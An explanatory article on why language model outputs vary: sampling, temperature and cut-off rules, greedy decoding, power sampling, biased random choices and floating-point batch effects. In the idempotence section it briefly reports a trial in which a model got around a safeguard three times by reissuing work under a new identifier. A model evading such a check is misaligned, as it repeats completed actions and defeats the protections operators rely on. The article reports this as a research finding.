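# Determinism and idempotence in language model outputs, and what they show about reasoning

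## How a language model produces text, and what counts as the same output

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a prompt, computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, and adds one piece at a time until it has a complete answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The choice of each piece is usually random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers, which sometimes contradict each other.

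In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) sent Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the same request five times in one day and got three different answers. The request included public documents about a blood glucose meter and one requirement to check: the study should include at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. One run (one pass from prompt to finished output) returned "Satisfied", another returned "Not satisfied", and the other three returned "Cannot determine". The "Satisfied" run quoted a study with ten meters, while the "Not satisfied" run quoted a different study from the same document, in which each meter provided only two measurements. The requirement doesn't specify which study it means, which may have contributed to the disagreement, but its wording was the same in all five runs.

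Some people conclude from cases like this that the system does not reason, because its answers vary. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) come close to this view in *Unstable Intelligence*. They took 719 hypotheses from business journals and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether research had supported each one. They concluded that the system is fluent but understands little. In *AI gets a D*, Washington State University's press release on the study, Cicek said more bluntly that AI tools "don't understand what they're talking about".

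Their numbers mix accuracy with consistency, though. In the 2025 round, GPT-5 mini was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9%. So it gave the same answer every time on 86.8% of them, and only the remaining 13.2%, where its answers varied, can support an argument from variation alone. GPT-5 mini is now an old, small model, but newer ones vary too. Suzuki tested seven models through two routes each, such as the developer's own service and a cloud company's, and in twelve of the fourteen combinations of model and route, the verdict changed on at least one of 70 prompts.

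### The generation loop

A program running a language model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and feeds them to a neural network. The network is in effect a very large formula whose constants the developers fixed during training. It returns a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the unfinished phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more.

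Logits can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so the program converts them into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p_i = exp(u_i) / (exp(u_1) + exp(u_2) + … + exp(u_V))

Here u_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. For the four-word example it works out like this:

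| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Random numbers that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 | 0 to 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 | 0.44 to 0.77 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.92 to 1 |

After the network produces the probabilities, a small routine outside it, called the sampler, chooses the next token. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) describes the sampler as a function with two inputs, the list of probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1. The last column of the table shows one simple way to build such a function, which is to lay the probabilities end to end and pick the token whose interval contains the random number. A draw of 0.30 gives "all", and a draw of 0.60 gives "the". The program then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure on the longer text until the sampler picks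 a special token that marks the end.

Two runs of this toy example would pick the same word only about one time in three (0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08² ≈ 0.33), even though the network computed exactly the same thing in both. In many real cases, one word is much more likely than the others. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, Jurafsky and Martin expect "Charles" to be very likely, and "Darwin" to be the most likely word after "Charles". Random draws from probabilities like those will nearly always agree.

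The network computes a distribution for the next token, and the sampler chooses from it. A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities that the model, with its sampling settings, gives to all possible outputs for one prompt, and a single answer is one draw from it. In the glucose meter case, the service did not accept temperature zero, the setting that makes the sampler always take the most probable token (also called greedy decoding), so some variation was bound to occur. Random sampling explains why the five runs differed, but it does not explain why three incompatible verdicts each had a real chance of appearing, because the sampler can only draw from the probabilities the network computes. That spread of verdicts is the relevant evidence for criticising the model's grasp of the documents.

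### Chains of thought

Many models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The technique began as a way of phrasing prompts. *Large Lemma Miners* (2025), a paper on computer-checked hardware proofs, describes a version in which the user shows the model example questions with the steps to each answer written out. A cruder version adds "think step by step" to the question. A reasoning model is a language model whose developers trained it to write a long chain of thought without such prompting. These models get their name from that training, so the name isn't evidence that the text they write amounts to reasoning.

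The program generates a chain of thought in the same loop as any other output, drawing one token at a time and appending each to the text. The chain of thought is therefore part of the network's input when the model produces its final answer, so two runs that began with the same prompt may be working from quite different text by then.

### What determinism depends on

A process is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. Published descriptions disagree about whether language models are deterministic. Stack Overflow's *Reliability for unreliable LLMs* (2025), an article for programmers, calls them "fundamentally non-deterministic". *Large Lemma Miners* calls them "fundamentally deterministic" and attributes the variation to the random way people use them. Both descriptions are defensible because they are based on different definitions of the input.

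If the prompt counts as the only input, a model with a random sampler is not deterministic. But computers usually get their random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same sequence. Simmons points out that once the random numbers count as inputs, the sampler is a deterministic function, and so is the generation of the whole text. Simmons compares this to a coin toss, where physics determines the result once the coin is in the air, but people call it random because they can't tell the starting positions that lead to heads from those that lead to tails.

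In theory, the prompt and the seed determine a given model's output. In practice they often don't, because computers round their arithmetic, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will produce exactly the same outputs. The server is therefore deterministic for its operator, but not for an individual user, who sends only one of those requests and can't see the others. The output is deterministic if the hardware and the server load are counted as inputs along with the prompt and the seed.

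Users of commercial services rarely know everything that affects the output. Jurafsky and Martin note that providers silently put their own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text. For one Claude model, these instructions ran to 1,700 words. Other things can also change without users knowing. Suzuki ran each prompt five times a day on two consecutive days with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model. Each prompt got the same verdict in all five runs within a day, but for one or two prompts the verdict changed between days, which a one-day test would have missed. The model's listed name stayed the same.

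### Four kinds of sameness

"The same output" must be defined as carefully as "the same input". Asked whether 91 is a prime number, a model might answer "No, because 91 = 7 × 13" in one run and "91 is not prime: it is 7 times 13" in another. The wording differs, but the answer and the reason are the same.

These runs have the same final answer, "no". They also have the same meaning, because they reach that answer for the same reason. Their text differs, and their bits are not identical, which would require every number the computer calculated to match down to the last binary digit.

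Runs can also match in some of the four senses and differ in others. If the top token has a probability of 0.4431 in one run and 0.4432 in another, the bits differ, but the sampler will almost certainly pick the same token, and the text may be identical. A run that produced "No, because 91 is divisible by 3" would have the same final answer as the other two runs but a different meaning, and its reason would be false. Identical bits guarantee identical text, which guarantees the same meaning and final answer, but a matching final answer doesn't guarantee that anything else matches.

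How much a model's output varies depends heavily on whether the researcher compares text, evidence or verdicts. When Claude Opus 5.5 was given each of Suzuki's 70 prompts five times in a day through Anthropic's own service, its text differed on all 70, the passages it cited as evidence differed on 23, and its verdict differed on 11. Its verdict was therefore consistent on 84% of the prompts, although its text was consistent on none. On some prompts, the verdict stayed the same while the cited evidence changed.

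Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, found an even wider gap at temperature zero with a fixed seed. They counted the questions on which all ten runs matched, first by raw text and then by extracted answer, which treats "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" as the same. On a set of questions about humorous misspellings of band and film names, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs 95.2% of the time, but its raw text did not match across all ten runs on any question. On college mathematics, the raw text again never matched, and the answers matched across all ten runs on only half of the questions. GPT-4o is long outdated, but the comparison still shows that two tasks can look equally unstable by raw text when the answers are much more stable on one than on the other.

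Bits, text and short answers can be compared mechanically, but comparing meaning requires a judge, which can be another language model. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), a study of language models that answer questions about documents, about 1% to 7% of outputs differed as strings. When a language model judged equivalence, more than 99% counted as the same, though any mistakes by the judge would affect that figure.

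Another option is to convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects what the text is about, and measure how similar the embeddings are. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, did this with 15 questions about bird flu. They asked each question 30 times with ordinary random sampling and averaged the similarity over all 435 pairs of responses. They also tested reworded versions of each question, and mean consistency across the whole study was between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. This scale makes the scores look a little higher, because the raw measure runs from −1 to 1 and a reported 0.93 corresponds to a raw similarity of 0.86. A more serious concern is that embeddings reflect a text's topic as well as its claims, so a response affirming that the virus can pass through breast milk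 could well score as similar to one denying it. The study is good evidence that the chatbots covered the same topics each time, but weaker evidence that they always reached the same conclusion.

Differences in bits or wording are weak evidence that a model isn't reasoning. A mathematician who explains twice why 91 is not prime will probably choose different words the second time. Variation is stronger evidence when the final answer changes, or when the answer stays the same but the reasons for it change.

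### Idempotence

Discussions of this subject often use the term "idempotence", and often misuse it. An operation is idempotent if applying it again to its own result changes nothing, or in symbols f(f(x)) = f(x). Taking the absolute value of a number is idempotent, because −3 becomes 3 and 3 stays 3. Doubling a number is deterministic but not idempotent, since 3 becomes 6 and then 12. An operation can also be idempotent without being deterministic. An example is drawing one name at random from a hat and throwing the others away. The result can differ each time someone starts with a full hat, but drawing again from what is left always gives the same name.

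A language model takes in text and returns text. A model instructed to correct grammar would be idempotent if, given its own corrected text, it returned that text unchanged. Testing idempotence requires pasting the output back in, since typing the same question twice tests only determinism.

Programmers call a request idempotent, in a closely related sense, if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by one degree is not. Online payment systems need this property because a customer's computer may resend a request after a network failure, and the customer should not be charged twice. Each request usually carries an identifier. If the same identifier arrives again, the system returns the stored result and does nothing else. A service can handle requests to a language model this way, but that does not make the model more repeatable,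 because the model does not run on the repeated request.

The method fails if the repeat has a new identifier. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) reports a small trial in which a language model had to continue a task after an error. The safeguard flagged a conflict over completed work three times, and each time the model got around it by using a new identifier. The trial used one small model and one prompt, so a better prompt might help.

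The loose use of "idempotent" probably comes from this engineering context, where "the same request gives the same result" sounds like a fair summary. In *Idempotency Is Not Optional in LLM Pipelines*, Pan (2026) first defines idempotence correctly: running an operation many times has the same result as running it once. A paragraph later, Pan gives the "classic definition" as "same input, same output", which is the definition of determinism. People who complain that a chatbot is not idempotent usually also mean that it is not deterministic, because they asked it the same thing twice and got different answers.

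## How temperature and sampling rules control randomness

The network supplies the logits, but the program that runs it can reshape the probabilities before the sampler draws from them. The main control is temperature, a number T that divides every logit before the program applies the softmax formula:

p_i = exp(u_i / T) / (exp(u_1 / T) + exp(u_2 / T) + … + exp(u_V / T))

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they were. For a vocabulary of just three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives these values (rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more than 1):

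| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

When two tokens' logits differ by 1, the more probable token is e^(1/T) times as likely as the other at temperature T. This ratio is about 2.7 at temperature 1, 7.4 at 0.5 and 1.6 at 2. As T approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit and the probability of the most probable token approaches 1. Setting T to exactly zero would make the formula divide by zero, so programs use greedy decoding when the temperature is set to zero.

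Temperature never changes how tokens rank by probability. If the network gives a wrong token the highest logit, lowering the temperature only makes the model choose that token more often.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of being selected. If the unlikely tokens together hold 1% of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one. Programs therefore often discard the least likely tokens before sampling and scale up the probabilities of the rest so that they total 1.

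Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, the sampler at temperature 1 can only pick A or B, with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p adds tokens in order from the most probable until their total probability reaches p. With p = 0.9, it keeps A and B, which total 0.91, and drops C. Min-p keeps every token that has at least a given fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.2, the threshold is 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.13, and C falls below it.

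All these rules give the same result at temperature 1, but they react differently when the temperature changes. This table shows which tokens survive if the program applies the temperature first:

| Rule | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | A, B | A, B | A, B, C |
| Min-p, fraction 0.2 | A | A, B | A, B, C |

At temperature 0.5, min-p leaves only A, so the choice at that step is deterministic even though the temperature isn't zero. Programs can also apply the cutoff before the temperature, which gives different results for the same settings. The temperature alone therefore doesn't determine how random a system is.

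### Noise and seeds

The sampler described earlier laid the probabilities end to end and used one random number to pick an interval. An equivalent method gives each token its own random number and involves no explicit probabilities at all. The program picks the token with the largest value of

u_i / T + g_i, where g_i = −ln(−ln r_i)

and r_i is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The added term g_i is called Gumbel noise.

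This method selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. The quantity −ln r_i behaves like a random waiting time with an average of 1. Adding the logit and taking the largest total is equivalent to dividing each token's waiting time by exp(u_i / T) and picking the token with the shortest result. Each token's probability of being picked is its value of exp(u_i / T) divided by the sum of those values for all tokens, which is the softmax formula.

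Suppose the random numbers for A, B and C are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50. The noise terms are then −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. At temperature 1 the totals are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so the sampler picks B even though A has a higher logit. At temperature 0.5 the same noise gives 3.81, 3.50 and 0.37, so the sampler picks A. Multiplying every total by T doesn't change which is largest, so the rule is equivalent to picking the largest u_i + T × g_i. In this form, temperature scales the noise, which disappears at temperature zero.

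The whole output is still a fixed function of the prompt, the settings and the noise. Top-k and top-p don't change this, as Simmons notes for the interval method.

A seed fixes the random numbers used in sampling but not the logits, which rounding can change slightly. The text also depends on the sampling program. Given the same seed, a program that uses Gumbel noise and one that uses probability intervals will generally produce different text, although both sample from the same distribution.

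### Which settings users can still change

People who run an open-weight model (one whose trained constants are public) themselves can set the temperature, cut-off rules and seed, but users of commercial services often can't. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* requires developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and the service rejects some values with an error. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* says that the older GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p only when reasoning effort is set to "none", and that the original GPT-5 models don't accept them. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, fixes both settings on Kimi K2.6 but not on its earlier models. Google may be more permissive, since sample code in TanStack's programming guide *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions* sets a temperature of 0.3 for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

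The evidence on seeds is weaker. An unofficial reference, *openai chat completions*, lists the seed among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 reject. It also lists temperature as always fixed on GPT-5.2, which contradicts OpenAI's own guide, so it may be wrong about seeds too.

A service that ignores a sampling setting, instead of rejecting it with an error message, can mislead researchers. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A researcher could request temperature zero there, get ordinary random sampling, and wrongly report the variation in outputs as occurring at temperature zero.

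Anthropic and OpenAI both offer an "effort" setting instead, which controls how much a model writes before answering but doesn't remove the random draw. So on many of the strongest models, every answer a user sees is sampled randomly at a temperature the developer chose.

### The most probable token and the most probable text

Greedy decoding often doesn't produce the most probable text. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The most probable second token has a probability of 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and then the most probable token after it, which gives a text with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The best text that begins with B has a higher probability, 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Comparing all complete texts would always find the most probable one, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^50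 possible texts of ten tokens.

The most probable answer is different again, because many texts can express the same answer. Suppose A has two other continuations, with probabilities of 0.3 each, and B has one other, with a probability of 0.1:

| Text | Probability | Answer it gives |
|---|---|---|
| A, best continuation | 0.24 | yes |
| A, second continuation | 0.18 | no |
| A, third continuation | 0.18 | no |
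| B, best continuation | 0.36 | no |
| B, second continuation | 0.04 | yes |

Sampling at temperature 1 returns "no" 72% of the time. Greedy decoding returns "yes" every time.

In this example, the model's own probabilities make the temperature-zero answer unlikely, though people sometimes treat such output as the model's real answer without the randomness. Temperature zero is one way of choosing an output from the model's distribution, and its main advantage is that it gives (nearly) the same result each time. The example is artificial, and on easy questions the greedy answer, the most probable text and the most probable answer will usually agree.

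### Sharpening whole sequences

A low temperature sharpens the probability distribution for each token separately. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) instead sharpened the distribution over complete texts. They raised the probability of every possible text to a power α greater than 1 and rescaled the results to total 1. They proved that sampling at temperature 1/α is not equivalent to this, although people often assume it is.

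The five texts in the table show how lowering the temperature differs from sharpening whole texts. With α = 4, the matching temperature is 0.25, and the sampler compares 0.6⁴ with 0.4⁴ for the first token, so it picks A 84% of the time. Sharpening whole texts compares the sum of the fourth powers of the probabilities of the texts that begin with A (0.24⁴ + 0.18⁴ + 0.18⁴ ≈ 0.005) with the same sum for B (0.36⁴ + 0.04⁴ ≈ 0.017), so it picks B 76% of the time. Whole-text sharpening favours a first token with a few very probable continuations over the one a low temperature favours, which has many moderately probable continuations. This preference could help on a maths problem, where a probable first step may not lead to any particular solution.

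Nobody can compute the sharpened distribution directly, because it requires a sum over all possible texts. Karan and Du approximated it with a standard statistical method called Metropolis–Hastings. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, goes back to a random position, rewrites everything from there, and compares the two versions. Its chance of keeping the new version depends mainly on how probable each version is under the sharpened distribution. After ten attempts, it moves to the next block. On their maths test, this method used about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

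The researchers didn't retrain the network, but its scores rose a great deal. These are their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024, on competition maths (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
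| Whole-text sharpening | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Further training on maths problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The low temperature alone produced most of the improvement, without extra computation. On the maths problems, it accounted for 19 of the 25 points gained.

It is also doubtful that sharpening, in the mathematical sense, explains the rest. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the samplers never get close to the distribution they are meant to approximate, and in practice just search for high-probability text. One method they tested, *Power-SMC* (2026), extends many partial texts at once and is 7 to 40 times faster than the original. They compared it with a much cruder procedure that runs 16 texts in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of only the four most probable. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.6%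 with *Power-SMC* and 70.0% with the crude procedure.

Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the sharpened distribution much more closely. This gave one model the best scores of any method they tried, but it failed completely for Qwen2.5-7B because the outputs collapsed into very short texts. Every extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than 1, so short texts have an advantage unrelated to correctness. Karan and Du's outputs were slightly longer than ordinary ones (679 tokens on average against 600), which fits the criticism that their sampler wasn't reaching its stated target.

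Researchers also disagree about whether Karan and Du's method preserves variety. Karan and Du report that it does, because when they drew many answers to one problem, at least one was correct as often as with ordinary sampling. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) argues that this measure shows only that a correct answer is still reachable, not how the probability is spread over different answers. The spread matters for methods that combine many runs, such as majority voting.

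The same network can get half the questions on a maths test wrong under one sampling rule and only a quarter wrong under another. Test scores therefore measure a network together with its sampler, and a wrong answer at temperature 1 is only weak evidence that the network couldn't have produced the right one.

### Temperature and accuracy

The large gain from low temperature in Karan and Du's table comes from a model without the additional training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. In Talwar and colleagues' tests, lowering the temperature to 0.25 raised the MATH500 score of the raw version of Qwen2.5-7B from 39.0% to 63.1%, but raised the chatbot version's score only from 73.1% to 75.4%. The chatbot version did slightly worse on the science questions. Chatbot training probably already concentrates the probabilities, so lowering the temperature has less effect.

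Studies of other trained models also find small effects. Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, gave xAI's Grok-4.1 39 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They tested temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, each with reasoning on and off, and with and without the instruction "Solve this step by step." With reasoning on and both prompts counted together, the model solved 42, 44, 43 and 43 out of 78 at the four temperatures.

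Salah and Muneer nonetheless find patterns when they split the results by prompt. Without the instruction, the model solved 23 of 39 problems at both middle temperatures, compared with 21 at temperature 0 and 20 at temperature 1. With the instruction, it did best at temperature 1, where it also solved 23. They conclude that users should tune temperature and prompt together. But they collected only one response per problem and setting, and luck could easily shift a total by two or three problems.

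The paper's most striking result has the same weakness. Reasoning increased the number of problems solved 6-fold at temperature 0 and 14.3-fold at temperature 1. The ratio rose because the number solved without reasoning fell from seven to three, a difference of only four answers.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran a much larger test, with 35 open-weight models, the same four temperatures and eight runs per setting. Roig filled a database with invented facts, generated documents from it with templates, and asked the models questions about the documents, so the correct answers were known in advance. Some questions were about people or things that didn't exist, which meant that any specific answer was made up.

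Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases. Chance would give 25% with four temperatures, so the advantage is real, but it is small. For six of the models, Roig compares the best and worst temperatures, and accuracy differed by 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points, compared with 72 points between the best and worst models. Most of the models also made up fewer answers at higher temperatures, which goes against the common advice to use temperature zero for factual work. One possible reason is that greedy decoding produces an invented answer every time that answer is even slightly more probable than an admission that the documents don't contain the answer.

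Temperature can do even less about errors that a model makes on almost every attempt. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models people's rankings of single items and asked which of two bundles of items a person would prefer. For some pairs, the rankings don't settle the matter, and the right response is to say so. At their default temperatures, all four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost always picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that bundle had one item and the other had 20. Few responses mentioned that this was an assumption. A lower temperature would most likely make this choice even more consistent, since it shifts probability towards whatever is already most probable.

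Stable answers can be wrong at temperature zero too. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, put 60 graduate economics problems to 38 models, in several versions, five times each at a requested temperature of zero. On a consistency scale where 1 means the same answer all five times, the average was about 0.87, but only 52.5% of the answers were correct. Adding an irrelevant passage to a problem lowered accuracy by 12 points and left consistency essentially unchanged. A user who ran each question five times and trusted the stable answers would not have noticed the damage. (The requests went through OpenRouter, so some of the models may not have run at temperature zero.)

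### Repetition loops

Greedy decoding can make a model repeat the same passage until it hits a length limit. Roig found that such runaway outputs were up to 48 times as common at temperature zero as at temperature 1, though that highest ratio could come from a model that rarely looped at either setting.

Greedy decoding probably gets stuck in loops because language models tend to give higher probability to a phrase that has already appeared in the text, and each repetition strengthens the pattern. Suppose that at the end of each repetition the model gives a 95% probability to starting the passage again and 5% to moving on. At temperature 1, the sampler leaves the loop after 20 repetitions on average. Greedy decoding never leaves it, because it always picks the most probable option. Salah and Muneer mention that DeepSeek recommends temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1,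 partly to prevent endless repetition.

Random sampling doesn't always prevent loops. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) studied models whose weights they had compressed to two bits each, which makes the models cheaper to run but much less precise. At temperature 0.6, the compressed models often got stuck in loops, sometimes after writing down an answer, so a looping model hasn't necessarily failed to find one. A compressed version of Qwen3-8B solved 17.2% of MATH500. The score rose to 74.2% when Alimaskina and colleagues added a program that detected loops and then either took the earlier answer or passed the problem to the uncompressed model. Some of that gain came from the uncompressed model, so the higher score doesn't measure what the compressed model could do alone.

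### Models asked to choose at random

Random sampling does not ensure that a model chooses evenly when asked to pick at random. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models, in many separate calls, to pick a value from a set with equal probability. The answers were heavily lopsided, with numbers such as 7 and 42 coming up far too often. With its chain of thought switched off, a Qwen3 model asked to pick a number from 1 to 100 returned 42 every time.

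In a more practical test, Gu and colleagues told models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, chosen with equal probability. They made 1,024 independent calls and calculated how often an attacker would succeed by always targeting the least-inspected server. The attacker would succeed 75% of the time against a truly random guard, 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash, and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which means those last two models each inspected one of the servers only about once in a thousand calls.

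The sampler drew at random throughout, so the bias came from the network's probabilities. Gu and colleagues examined these directly by asking open-weight models for a random digit from 0 to 9 with no chain of thought. OLMo3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, assigned a probability of 69% to 3 and 0.02% to 1. Its base version, before chatbot and reasoning training, was much closer to even, with every digit between 5.7% and 13.6%. That training may be responsible for much of the bias.

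Changing the sampler's settings doesn't fix this unevenness. Gu and colleagues varied temperature, top-p and top-k over wide ranges, and the answers failed the statistical test for evenness each time. Doubling the temperature only reduces the ratio between two probabilities to its square root. OLMo is about 3,500 times as likely to choose the digit 3 as the digit 1, so doubling the temperature still leaves 3 about 59 times as likely. Much higher temperatures bring the digits' probabilities closer together, but they do the same for all other tokens, and the models began to make formatting mistakes before their answers became even.

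When a model writes a chain of thought first, sampling the final answer may add little randomness, because the earlier text has often already determined the number. Some models correctly explained in their chains of thought what an even distribution was but still gave a biased answer.

The strongest models did much better when given an external source of randomness. With a seed and the code for a simple pseudo-random number generator, they could work through the calculation step by step and report the correct result. They could do this deterministic task even though a random sampler chose every token.

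## Why outputs can differ even at temperature zero

Repeated runs of the same prompt often produce different text even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. Atil and colleagues found this with GPT-4o.

The differences start with rounding. A computer rounds the results of its additions, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order in which it adds the numbers. On a shared server, that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. The resulting difference in a logit is tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and the outputs diverge from that token on.

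### Rounding and the order of addition

Language models usually run in BF16, a floating-point format that uses 16 bits per number. Like scientific notation, it stores a few significant digits and a separate exponent, so it can represent very large and very small numbers, but only with limited precision. From 1 up to 2, BF16 has just 128 values, spaced 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart. The computer rounds any result that falls between two of them.

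*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the order of addition changes the computed sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives the exact total, 1.0043. That is just over halfway from 1 to the next available value, 1.0078, so the computer rounds it up. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, it rounds the result, 1.0016, down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which it also rounds down to 1.

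Ordinary addition is associative, meaning that (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), but floating-point addition is not. More precise formats make the rounding errors smaller without removing them. FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, gives the same total in both orders for the sum above. But when Yuan and colleagues added 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in FP32, changing the order changed the last bits of the total.

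The rounding errors are usually very small. Thinking Machines added eight numbers that sum to exactly zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives) in 10,000 random orders, using a format more precise than FP32. They got 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

### How other people's requests change the order

Most servers run language models on graphics processors (GPUs), chips with many processing cores that work at the same time. To keep the cores busy, the server groups requests from different users into a batch and computes the next token for each request at once. Requests join the batch as they arrive and leave when their answers are complete, so the batch can change size many times during one answer.

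The routines that do the arithmetic divide up the work differently for different batch sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chip that has two cores and must add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With only one request, each core adds two of the numbers so that neither is idle, and the chip combines the results as (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there is enough work for both cores, so each handles whole requests and adds the numbers in sequence as ((a + b) + c) + d, which can round differently from the first sum.

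Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect on a GPU by multiplying a single row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The results for that row should have been identical, but they differed by up to 1,669. In relative terms, the difference is much smaller than it sounds, because each result was a sum of 4,096 products, many of them close to a million. Repeating the test gives the same discrepancy, so each calculation is deterministic. But it lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's numerical result does not depend on which or how many other requests the server processes with it.

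The other requests affect only the order of the arithmetic. Their text does not leak into the answer.

### The older explanation

The usual explanation had been that GPU threads (streams of instructions running in parallel) finish in a random order. If each thread adds its contribution to a shared total as soon as it finishes, small timing differences change the order of addition, and therefore the total, from run to run. Yuan and colleagues' paper gives a version of this explanation, which Thinking Machines quoted as an example of the view they were rejecting.

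Horace He and Thinking Machines reported in September 2025 that multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result every time, down to the last bit. If the older explanation were right, some of those results should have differed. Some routines do add numbers in the order they arrive, but the forward pass, the calculation that turns the text so far into logits, typically uses none of them. There is usually enough separate work for each core to do whole sums by itself, and a routine that has to split a sum can combine the parts in a fixed order. The forward pass therefore gives exactly the same result whenever the whole batch is the same.

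The older explanation fits model training better. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-weight models, traces nondeterminism in training mainly to additions of this kind in the calculations that adjust the model's weights.

With some software, outputs can vary in ordinary use even when a request is processed alone. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, ran Qwen3-8B on an Nvidia H100 GPU with one prompt, greedy decoding and no other requests in the batch. In one setup, four runs gave two different texts. The variation disappeared when they switched off the default attention routine, which combines information from earlier tokens. They did not establish what inside the routine caused the variation, so random thread order remains a possible cause. Thinking Machines' account probably still explains most of the variation on busy servers.

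### How a rounding error changes a word

Rounding can change the text at temperature zero only where the top two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two greedy runs on the same question, with these probabilities at the point where the texts split:

| Token | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |

The first run continued with "know" and the second with "have". A single rounding step in BF16 could account for the whole change, despite the gap of about six percentage points. Logits often fall between 16 and 32, where BF16 values are 0.125 apart. In the first run, "know" was 1.133 times as probable as "have", which is what a logit difference of 0.125 produces (e^0.125 ≈ 1.133). Qi and colleagues saw a step of exactly this size in their H100 test, where one logit fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th token and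 a competing token became the most probable.

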